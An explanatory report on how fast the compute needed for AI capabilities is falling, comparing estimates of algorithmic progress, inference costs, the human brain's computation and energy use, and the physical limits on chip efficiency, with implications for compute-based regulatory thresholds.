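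Evidence on the mixture-of-experts design suggests that scale matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a 2× gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies that found the gain grows with compute. They disagree about its size, with one finding 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰. Some other improvements help less as compute grows. Filtering out poor training text helps small runs, but one paper that Forethought describes found that it stops helping once there is enough compute.

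The NanoGPT speedrun, a competition among programmers, offers a check at small scale. Contestants train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as they can, using eight H100 chips and the same data. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), estimates from the speedrun's records that the compute needed at this size fell about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. Contestants saved nearly all of their time by doing fewer operations. Running the chips more efficiently made training only about 1.1 times faster from 2024 on, although the starting program was already well tuned. Some of the winning tricks probably work only at that size, so even 1.6-fold may overstate small-scale progress.

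The reason the big gains helped large training runs most is less clear. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If so, a cap on training runs might redirect their effort towards methods that work well at smaller scales. If small-scale gains are instead harder to find, the cap would slow algorithmic progress as well as limit compute. The historical record doesn't show which explanation is right, because compute grew throughout the period.

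### Why recent estimates run from 3× to 60× a year

The highest widely discussed figure, about 60-fold a year, comes from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which used a method much like Hernandez and Brown's. For each of a range of scores on an index that averages ten tests, Scher found the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to show how fast the compute needed was falling. Between 2023 and 2025 it fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on an average that gave more weight to scores with better data.

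| Estimate | Period | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in compute | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, speedrun | 2019–2026 | Loss, model size and data | 1.6× | 4.9 years |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2012–2023 | Loss, with compute growing | 2.1× | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss | 2.8× | 2.2 years |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess | Early 2026 | Capability, all training included | 10× | 1 year |
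| Scher, median | 2023–2025 | Test score | 16× | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | 2023–2025 | Test score | About 60× | 7 months |

Estimates differ partly because some use test scores instead of loss. Loss measures how well a model predicts text of every kind, whereas a developer can raise a test score by choosing training data that resembles the test. Companies now spend billions of dollars on data, much of it aimed at particular skills. Anson Ho, drawing on an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge, thinks that better data probably accounts for most of the recent gain. Without better data, a gain of 10× a year would be strange, because it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier with a broadly similar design.

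Gundlach is more sceptical about the contribution of better data and points to the programmer Andrej Karpathy's reconstruction of GPT-2. Karpathy matched the largest version on one test using fewer than 30 billion tokens, compared with about 100 billion in the original training. But the original training repeated the same text many times, so part of the saving would have been possible without better text. Gundlach thinks the case for better data is stronger on specialised tests, which are also the most likely to reveal a dangerous skill.

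Unlike pretraining loss, test scores also reflect reinforcement learning and other later training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that moving from ordinary models to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is equivalent to using ten times more pretraining compute. Scher's scores include that benefit, but the compute figures mostly cover pretraining alone. Scher believes the omitted compute was under 10% for most of the models, which would hardly change the result. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, which offsets some of the training compute they save.

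The remaining difference is between leaders and followers. Scher measures catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to reach a score that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is how much further the best developers get with a given amount of compute. Followers have an easier task, partly because they know it can be done and can use distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, whose outputs DistilBERT needed.

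Distillation doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. The *Rosetta Stone* paper, which introduced the capability score discussed earlier, left distilled models out of its main analysis, and including them made little difference. Its version of the record-breaking method gave a median improvement of about 10× a year, with individual results from 2× to 400×.

Scher's 60× is also partly due to noise. The yearly rates for individual scores ran from about 2× to 30,000×. The method picks the model with the lowest compute, so a model whose compute has been badly underestimated tends to set the record. Unusually wasteful models at the start of a line also distort the rate. One line began with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with perhaps a tenth of the compute, a gap too large to be a week's progress in algorithms. When Scher removed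 Grok 3 and another very large model, the average dropped to 44× while the median stayed at 16×, so the median is the better figure to use. Scher's own overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 200×. Anson Ho's estimate is 10×, with an equivalent range of 2× to 50×.

One pair of models shows that a rate in the tens per year is at least possible. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, outscored the older model with roughly a tenth of the training compute. Such catch-up rates are the relevant ones for a regulator worried about small developers reaching last year's frontier. A rate of about 3× is a better measure of how much a leading developer's pretraining improves at a given budget.

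### The cost of running a model

The price of using AI has also fallen quickly, and people sometimes cite that fall as if it were algorithmic progress in training. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 47% a quarter, which compounds to about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question with a model in OpenAI's o3 series. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question with GPT-5.6 Luna.

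This trend doesn't directly affect a training threshold. It matters more for chip control, because a lower price for running a model can mean that a given stock of chips supports more copies of it. But the price also reflects several things besides computation.

Better chips explain the smallest identifiable part of the fall in AI's cost. Roodman and Bye say the cost of AI fell six times faster than the cost of computing power. If they are comparing exponential rates, computing power became about 1.5 times cheaper a year. Dividing AI's 13-fold yearly fall by 1.5 leaves a fall of more than eightfold that other factors must explain.

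Pricing accounts for some of the fall in cost. The cost of reaching a given score falls 75× a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article, suggested that companies may instead be using investors' money to sell below cost. Such subsidies would exaggerate the trend only if they had grown over time.

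*The Price of Progress* (2025), also by Gundlach and colleagues, tried to remove these influences. It found that prices fell by a total of 5× to 10× a year for frontier models. To reduce the effect of changing profit margins, the researchers then looked only at open models, which any company can download and host. They also divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3× a year for algorithms. This is close to the 2.8× for training, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists both figures with a guess of 4× from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Their agreement is weak evidence, because the 3× describes the cost of running models and the 2.8× describes the compute needed to train them.

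Smaller models and shorter answers make up much of that algorithmic part. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, Qwen2.5-72B needs about 144 billion FLOP per token, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates only 3 billion parameters at a time, needs about 6 billion. Despite this 24-fold difference, Scher found that the two cost customers about the same per token, and that the newer model cost more per answer because it reasoned at greater length.

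Answers can also get shorter. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The total cost fell only about threefold because each token from the newer model cost more.

Nobody has worked out exactly how much each cause contributed to the 13-fold figure. If chips account for 1.5× and better models and software for 3×, a factor of nearly 3 remains, which would have to come from changes in pricing and differences between the two datasets.

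## What does the human brain show about the room that remains?

Past trends show how fast the compute requirement has fallen, but not how much further it can fall. The human brain offers some evidence, because it learns language, reasoning and practical skills on about 20 watts. By one reasonable estimate, a person's brain uses about 160 times less computation in its first twenty years than a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 28,000 times less energy. The energy figure is fairly reliable. The computation figure matters more for a compute threshold, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

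### Estimating the brain's computation

A brain doesn't perform floating-point operations, so nobody can count them. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith instead asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform any mental task that a brain can. He consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation.

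The method Carlsmith trusts most counts signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, which send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes. They connect at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, where a spike from one neuron changes how likely the next is to fire. Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, assumes that an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second:

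10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second

A simple model of one such event takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case synapses are more complicated. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A computer would also have to work out when each neuron fires, which takes between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, depending on the model. This gives the same range for the whole brain. Carlsmith thinks the range plausibly covers learning too, and that the brain's other signals, such as slow chemical ones, would add little.

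Several of these inputs are uncertain. Some earlier estimates assumed ten or more spikes a second, which would raise the total at least tenfold. Scaling up one very detailed model of a single neuron to the whole brain suggests 10²¹ FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and many duplicate each other's work, so a computer might not need to model each one. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower figure stronger.

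A second method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up to the whole brain. One version of EfficientNet, a 2019 image-recognition network, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that pace takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Suppose fully human performance would take 100 times more, and the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which holds 1–10% of the brain's neurons. The estimate for the whole brain would then be 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up".

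The third method relies on Landauer's principle, a law of physics under which erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. The brain's 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Because ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, this limits how many FLOP/s an ideal computer could perform on the brain's power. It is less reliable as a limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, which may work in ways nothing like computer arithmetic.

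Finally, some researchers estimate the brain's computing power by comparing how fast information moves through the brain and through supercomputers, assuming that both balance communication and computation in a similar way. Carlsmith reports these estimates but has not checked them.

| Method | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Counting synaptic events | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scaling up from the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
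| Scaling up from the retina | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Energy limit on ordinary arithmetic | 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ at most |
| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at under 10%. A cleverer design might need less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The 10¹⁵ figure assumes that the computer has all the memory it needs and can reach it quickly.

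Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is an estimate of how much arithmetic a computer would need to do to get the brain's results. People can't consciously do arithmetic anywhere near that fast. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) pointed out that a person might take several minutes to multiply two decimals, which is less than 0.008 FLOP/s.

### Twenty years of a brain and one training run

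Comparisons of brains with AI often mix up energy and power. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), for example, contrasts the 1,000-plus megawatt-hours it took to train GPT-3 with the brain's 20 watts. Megawatt-hours measure an amount of energy and watts measure a rate of use, so the comparison needs a length of time. Twenty years is a reasonable choice, since it covers childhood and most people's education:

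20 W × 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds = 1.26 × 10¹⁰ joules, or about 3.5 MWh

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds = 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP

GPT-3's training therefore took as much energy as about 300 brains use in twenty years. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, assume H100 chips that each achieve 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about 40% of their top speed, and draw 1,400 watts including their share of the servers, networking and cooling:

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

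2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds × 1,400 W = 3.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 97 GWh

That is about 28,000 times the brain's 3.5 MWh, because the training run uses about 160 times as many FLOP as the brain and the chips use about 175 times as much energy per FLOP (3.5 × 10⁻¹² joules, compared with the brain's 2 × 10⁻¹⁴).

The product doesn't depend on Carlsmith's estimate. Write C for the training compute, e for the chips' energy per FLOP, P for the brain's power, T for the twenty years and F for the brain's speed in FLOP/s. Then

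energy ratio = [C ÷ (F × T)] × [e × F ÷ P] = C × e ÷ (P × T)

F cancels out. A higher estimate of the brain's speed makes the first factor smaller and the second larger by the same amount:

| Assumed brain speed | FLOP in twenty years | Extra FLOP in the training run | Extra energy per FLOP in the chips | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 16,000× | 1.75× | 28,000× |
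| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10²³ | 160× | 175× | 28,000× |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.6× | 17,500× | 28,000× |

The rows have very different implications for a regulator. In the top row, nearly all the brain's advantage comes from how it learns. A developer who discovered an equally good method could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP, the level at which even the strictest treaty proposal would begin monitoring. In the middle row, the same discovery would put the model below both the European and the American thresholds. In the bottom row, the brain's advantage comes almost entirely from its hardware, and the model would still exceed the European threshold. Measuring the brain's energy use more accurately would not help determine which row is correct.

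The hardware factor is already shrinking. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the brain's computation per joule 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude above that of current AI hardware, assuming the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This implies that current hardware delivers about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, more than five times as much as the H100s in the example. At that efficiency, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 18 GWh. The energy ratio would fall to about 5,000, but the difference in FLOP would still be 160-fold.

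The ratio also depends on how much of a person the comparison includes. According to *The restless brain*, the brain accounts for about 20% of the body's energy use, so counting the whole body would cut the original ratio to about 5,500. There is no obvious way to separate the energy used for learning from the energy used for everything else the brain does. Concentrating on a task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5%.

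### Where the energy goes

Chips use more energy per operation largely because they have to move data. In figures that *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* takes from an earlier review, adding two 32-bit numbers uses about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching them from memory can use about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. Chip designers reduce the energy used for fetching by having the chip use each number many times after it is fetched.

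Communication takes a lot of energy in brains too. *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (2025) cites analyses which found that the brain uses most of its energy for communication between neurons and less for computation. *The restless brain* gives an estimate of 60–80% for signalling as a whole, but warns about how researchers arrived at it.

But a synapse stores the strength of a connection where it is used, so the brain has to send only spikes over long distances. A conventional chip also has to fetch the connection strengths from memory. If this explains much of the 175-fold difference, hardware that keeps memory and arithmetic together could narrow it. That would make training cheaper without reducing the FLOP that count toward a threshold.

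### The dispute over physical limits

Chips could become much more efficient than the brain if the brain is itself wasteful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had estimated that the brain is about six orders of magnitude less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on LessWrong, argued that this estimate was badly wrong. In a summary he supplied for *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Cannell claimed that the brain is close to the best that a practical 10-watt computer could be, and that conventional chips are approaching the same limit.

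Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), but a component that used so little would go wrong almost half the time. Cannell puts the energy for reliable switching at around 1 eV, 50 times more. Cannell argues that a synapse needs more still, because it does work comparable to multiplying two 8-bit numbers, using a varying physical quantity that takes many charged particles to represent precisely. The minimum for that is about 6,000 eV. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, this comes to about 1 watt, and Cannell estimates that signals along the brain's wiring need perhaps another watt. If so, the brain uses only about ten times the minimum.

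The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain Is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that physics does not require most of this energy use. A computer can use a large amount of energy to hold a bit reliably and recover nearly all of it when erasing the bit. It could also multiply digitally, which requires a minimum of less than 0.32 eV, nearly 20,000 times below Cannell's figure. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement. Cannell answered that the original claim concerned only conventional computers, which lose the energy at each step, as brains and today's chips do, and that machines that recover it may never be practical at room temperature. DaemonicSigil objected that this is an engineering limit, which future engineers might get round.

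Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, questions even the engineering limit in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). Chips send signals along their wires at about 500 millivolts because transistors need that much to switch reliably, but the wires could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Energy loss rises with the square of the voltage, so chips lose roughly 700², or about half a million, times as much energy in their wires as they would at the lower voltage. To avoid this loss, engineers would need a tiny voltage converter at every transistor or a new kind of switch. Byrnes describes laboratory demonstrations of some of these ideas but doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

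One participant also calculated that a signal in 100 metres of a particular coaxial cable would lose about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times less than the minimum Cannell had proposed for wires. The cable is far too thick to put on a chip, but the calculation shows that the proposed minimum is not a law of nature. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who organised the prize, had given a talk on Cannell's views and ended up "much more skeptical" of them.

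Physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed before this dispute expected the brain to be well short of Landauer's limit. Jess Riedel, in *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation came anywhere near it. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, Wolpert made the same point about axons, the long fibres that carry spikes, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to pass on a single bit. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons may be at or near the physical limit on how small they can be, but a component of the smallest possible size can still use far more energy than physics requires.

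The critics were right about the physics. Cannell's narrower claim, that chips of the present kind can't improve by anything close to a millionfold, held up better. That claim depends more on the details of chip design than on brains.

Cannell also drew a conclusion about software, which matters more to a compute threshold. Evolution had as long to improve how the brain learns as it had to improve the brain's hardware, so if the hardware is efficient, there may be little room for better algorithms. Cannell admits that this argument is softer and less quantitative. Other participants objected that people differ widely in ability while their brains use similar amounts of energy, which is hard to explain if human learning is close to the best possible. Cannell attributed the differences to the combined effect of biology and experience. Even if Cannell is right about the brain, today's training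 methods could still be 160 times less efficient than it is.

### Are brains more efficient at using what they know?

Once trained, a model may use less energy than a person to do the same work. *More than MACs* (2025) compares the energy that people and language models use per word. At 200 words a minute, a speaker spends 0.3 seconds on each word, and a brain running at 20 watts uses 6 joules in that time. Language models on H100-class chips used distinctly less energy per word.

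This is consistent with the chips using more energy per FLOP, because the models do far less arithmetic. A dense model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 4 × 10¹¹ per word at two tokens per word. At the chip efficiency assumed above, that takes 1.4 joules. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in 0.3 seconds, about 750 times as many as the model does per word.

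The comparison is somewhat biased toward the model, because the brain is also seeing, hearing and keeping the body alive during those 0.3 seconds, and a reasoning model may generate thousands of words before it answers. Even so, brains are not always more efficient than models, and their clearest advantage is in learning.

Energy may not be much of an obstacle to human-level AI, even if chips are less efficient than the brain. In the prize discussion, Byrnes pointed out that if a computer matched a person but used 1,000 times the brain's power, its electricity would still cost less than a minimum-wage worker. It would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

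### Is a childhood comparable to a training run?

The most common objection to the comparison is that evolution has already partly trained a newborn's brain. Nervous systems evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and the 3.5 MWh includes none of the energy used in that process. If childhood is only the last stage of a much longer training run, as fine-tuning is for a language model, then the 160-fold saving isn't real.

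Evolution can't have trained the brain in quite that sense, however, because its results have to fit in the genome. *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* puts genetic information on the scale of billions of bits, whereas the brain has at least 100 trillion synapses. Even at one bit per synapse, the genome could set fewer than one in a thousand of them individually. A pretrained model, by contrast, begins fine-tuning with every parameter already set.

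People inherit something closer to the code for a training run: a layout for the brain, rules for changing its connections and some built-in drives. AI developers also start with code that took years of research to write, and those years don't count toward any threshold for a particular model. If researchers found a design as good as the brain's, they could reuse it in every later run without repeating the search. The objection is stronger as a warning about how hard that search might be. Evolution needed an enormous number of lives to find its design, and researchers may or may not have a shortcut.

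Models and people also learn different things. Someone who listened to speech for eight hours a day at 200 words a minute would hear about 700 million words in twenty years. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens processes about 5 trillion words, or 7,000 times as many, and learns something about medicine, law and programming in dozens of languages, which is more than any one person knows. Some of the extra computation therefore goes toward extra knowledge, and matching one twenty-year-old might take much less than 10²⁶ FLOP even with today's methods. This gives regulators little reassurance, because a dangerous skill may not require such broad knowledge.

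People also learn from far more than words. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each carried just one bit a second, one eye would deliver about 4 × 10¹⁴ bits in twenty years of waking life. That is similar to the amount of training data for large language models, which *Natural Intelligence* (2025) puts at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bits. Children may need few words partly because they have learned so much about the world by sight. A model trained on video might need less text, but processing the video would take computation too.

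A developer can train a model once and run millions of copies, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. Spread over a million copies, the 97 GWh used in training comes to about 97 kWh each, roughly 1/36 of what one brain uses in twenty years. Copying makes an expensive training run worth paying for and gives developers less reason to look for a method as energy-efficient as the brain's. It doesn't change whether a run crosses a computing-power threshold, which applies to the run however many copies follow.

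The brain proves that a physical system can learn a wide range of skills on 3.5 MWh, but it isn't necessarily the best possible learner. Evolution had to work with slow cells, a limited food supply and a skull small enough for birth, and it could never start again with a new design. Computers don't have these restrictions, so they might eventually learn with less computation than a brain does.

The brain proves that the saving is possible, but nobody can yet say which of its features a developer would have to copy to get it, or how long it would take to find out. One neuroscientist told Open Philanthropy that the field still cannot reliably measure how a single neuron in a living animal turns its inputs into outputs. Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, writes that it remains unclear why the brain works so efficiently, although researchers have described its connections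 and rhythms at length.

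## How much more efficient can chips become?

Chip designers can measure where a processor's energy goes, so they can estimate how much hardware can improve more directly than anyone can for learning methods. Leading AI chips do about 40% more arithmetic per joule each year. Conventional chips could probably become another 100 to 300 times more efficient before reaching the limits of their technology, but the largest sources of past gains are nearly used up. Several unconventional designs could go beyond those limits, though none has yet trained a large language model.

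### The recent trend

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that efficiency grows 40% a year, doubling about every two years. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found a faster rate, 55% a year, for Nvidia's best data-centre chips between 2007 and 2025. Their trend runs from 32-bit arithmetic on the older chips to 16-bit on the newer ones, so it includes a one-time gain from using shorter numbers.

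Performance per dollar has grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch measures performance by the method in the American export rules, so calculating with shorter numbers doesn't by itself raise the estimate. But performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100.

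Saving energy reduces the total cost of computing only slightly. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that an H100 costing $30,000 would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. An equally expensive chip that used no electricity would cut the combined cost of chip and electricity by only about 9%.

### Where the gains came from

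Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has broken down the company's progress by cause. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), he reported that the speed of a single Nvidia chip rose about 5,000-fold in 12 years and its energy efficiency about 1,250-fold. These figures are for inference, with each chip using the shortest number format it supports.

| Source of the gain in speed, 2012–2024 | Factor |
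|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32× |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5× |
| Smaller transistors | 3× |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2× |
| Two pieces of silicon sold as one chip | 2× |

Shorter numbers helped most because the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of their length. The chip has to multiply every bit of one number by every bit of the other, which takes 256 one-bit multiplications for 16-bit numbers and only 16 for 4-bit ones. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. Even if models could work with 2-bit numbers, the energy of a multiplication would fall by at most another factor of four. Dally's lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) described ways to get more accuracy from the same number of bits, such as letting groups of numbers share a scaling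 factor. With these, Nvidia's 4-bit format is about as accurate as an ordinary 6-bit one.

Gains from specialised circuits are also close to their limit. On an older chip, fetching and decoding an instruction and loading its inputs took 20 times as much energy as the single multiplication and addition it performed. Nvidia then added instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers, so that one fetch covers 128 operations or more. On current chips, this overhead is about 11% of the energy used for arithmetic, so removing it would save only about a tenth of the energy the two use together.

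Smaller transistors contributed 3× in 12 years, or less than 10% a year. Skipping zeros helps only when a model contains enough of them in the right pattern. The last factor in the table, a second piece of silicon, is not an efficiency gain because it uses more power as well as adding speed.

Moving data can use far more energy than the arithmetic itself. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per watt, the rate at which a chip can fetch data for each watt of power, grew by only 19% a year, far more slowly than arithmetic speed per watt. Chips therefore have to use each number more times after fetching it.

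*The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) describes a standard way to calculate how many times. Dividing a chip's top speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must perform on each byte to stay busy. For Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, using the 8-bit figures that NVIDIA publishes:

17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 19.2 × 10¹² bytes per second ≈ 910 FLOP per byte

When a model with 8-bit parameters serves one user at a time, the chip performs only 2 FLOP for each byte it fetches from memory, so it runs at about 0.2% of its top speed. The chip would have to serve about 450 users at once to reach top speed. Training reuses each parameter for thousands of tokens at once, so faster memory speeds up inference much more than training.

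*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* notes that Nvidia's Rubin chip is not clearly better than Blackwell in peak arithmetic per joule, because each Rubin chip draws about twice the power. Yet Nvidia advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt, largely because of faster memory and connections. That figure is Nvidia's own projection for one favourable task, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* also reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

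### The limits of conventional chips

The lowest possible limit for ordinary computing is Landauer's bound on the heat from erasing a bit:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A Rubin chip uses around 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for a 4-bit operation, about 20 million times as much. This comparison overstates the gap, since one operation erases many bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits on this scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

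Ho and colleagues estimated a more practical limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. They added the energy lost in switching transistors to the energy lost in charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

- Q is the heat from switching one transistor. Ho and colleagues allow 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, well above Landauer's bound, because a transistor has to hold its state reliably.
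- N is the number of transistors that switch in one 4-bit operation, between 30 and 3,000. They assume that each switch also charges one wire.
- c is the capacitance of a metre of wire, which determines how much charge it takes to raise the voltage. It has barely changed in 15 years, and they allow for at most a tenfold improvement.
- L is the average length of a wire, between 12.5 and 190 nanometres.
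- V is the voltage, between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today.

They drew values at random from these ranges many times and found a typical limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Each consideration brings the limit closer to existing chips:

| | 4-bit operations per joule | Compared with Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin at top speed | About 1.7 × 10¹³ | 1× |
| Landauer's bound, with 300 bits erased per operation | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 70,000× |
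| Reliable transistors, ignoring wires | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 1,100× |
| Reliable transistors and wires | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 280× |

In 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated that chips could become about 207 times as energy-efficient as the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. Rubin performs 4 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, which leaves a possible further improvement of 130× to 170×. For 4-bit arithmetic, the remaining improvement is 240× to 310×. This range is higher because the estimate assumes that 4-bit operations take a sixteenth of the energy of 16-bit ones, while Rubin performs them only about nine times faster. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

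If efficiency improved by 40% a year, a 150-fold gain would take about 15 years. The industry's plans imply a much smaller gain. In the 2022 industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing between transistors shrinks from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037 and the voltage falls to 0.6 volts. If wires shorten in proportion, the energy lost in them would fall only about 1.7-fold. The calculated limit assumes much smaller transistors and lower voltages than anyone has planned.

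Designers can save some energy without smaller transistors. Dally expects about another factor of ten from better number formats, skipping more zeros and moving less data. Nvidia's researchers have built a tiny test chip that performs 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule when half the inputs are zero, five or six times Rubin's peak rate. But chips run slowly at low voltage, and the test chip reaches that efficiency at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range. Its speed ranges from 152 to 1,760 megahertz. A company that ran its processors at a tenth of their speed would need ten times as many, which makes little sense while the chips cost far more than the electricity.

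### Alternatives to conventional chips

Ho and colleagues' limit applies to digital chips that keep memory separate from arithmetic, represent information as electric charge and lose the energy of each switch as heat. Each alternative changes at least one of these features or gives up flexibility to save energy.

Analogue in-memory computing performs the arithmetic where the parameters are stored. Each memory cell holds a parameter as its conductance, meaning how easily it lets current through. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, and the current through each cell is its voltage times its conductance. The currents add up where the cells share a wire, so the chip multiplies and sums without fetching any parameters. Some designs use stored charge instead of current. EnCharge AI, an American company, announced a card of this kind in 2025. The company says it performs more than 200 trillion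 operations a second on 8.25 watts. That is about 24 trillion operations per joule, perhaps three times Rubin's peak for 8-bit numbers.

Analogue signals are noisy, and converting them to and from digital form uses up part of the saving. Analogue chips suit inference far better than training, which requires millions of tiny, precise changes to the parameters. Large models also need a huge number of memory cells. Digital chips with more memory on the same silicon as the processor get part of the benefit without the noise, but large models still need many of them. According to Wccftech, Nvidia's Groq 3 inference chip reads its internal memory at 150 terabytes a second, nearly eight times as fast as Rubin reads its main memory. That internal memory holds only 500 megabytes, so a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would need 2,000 chips.

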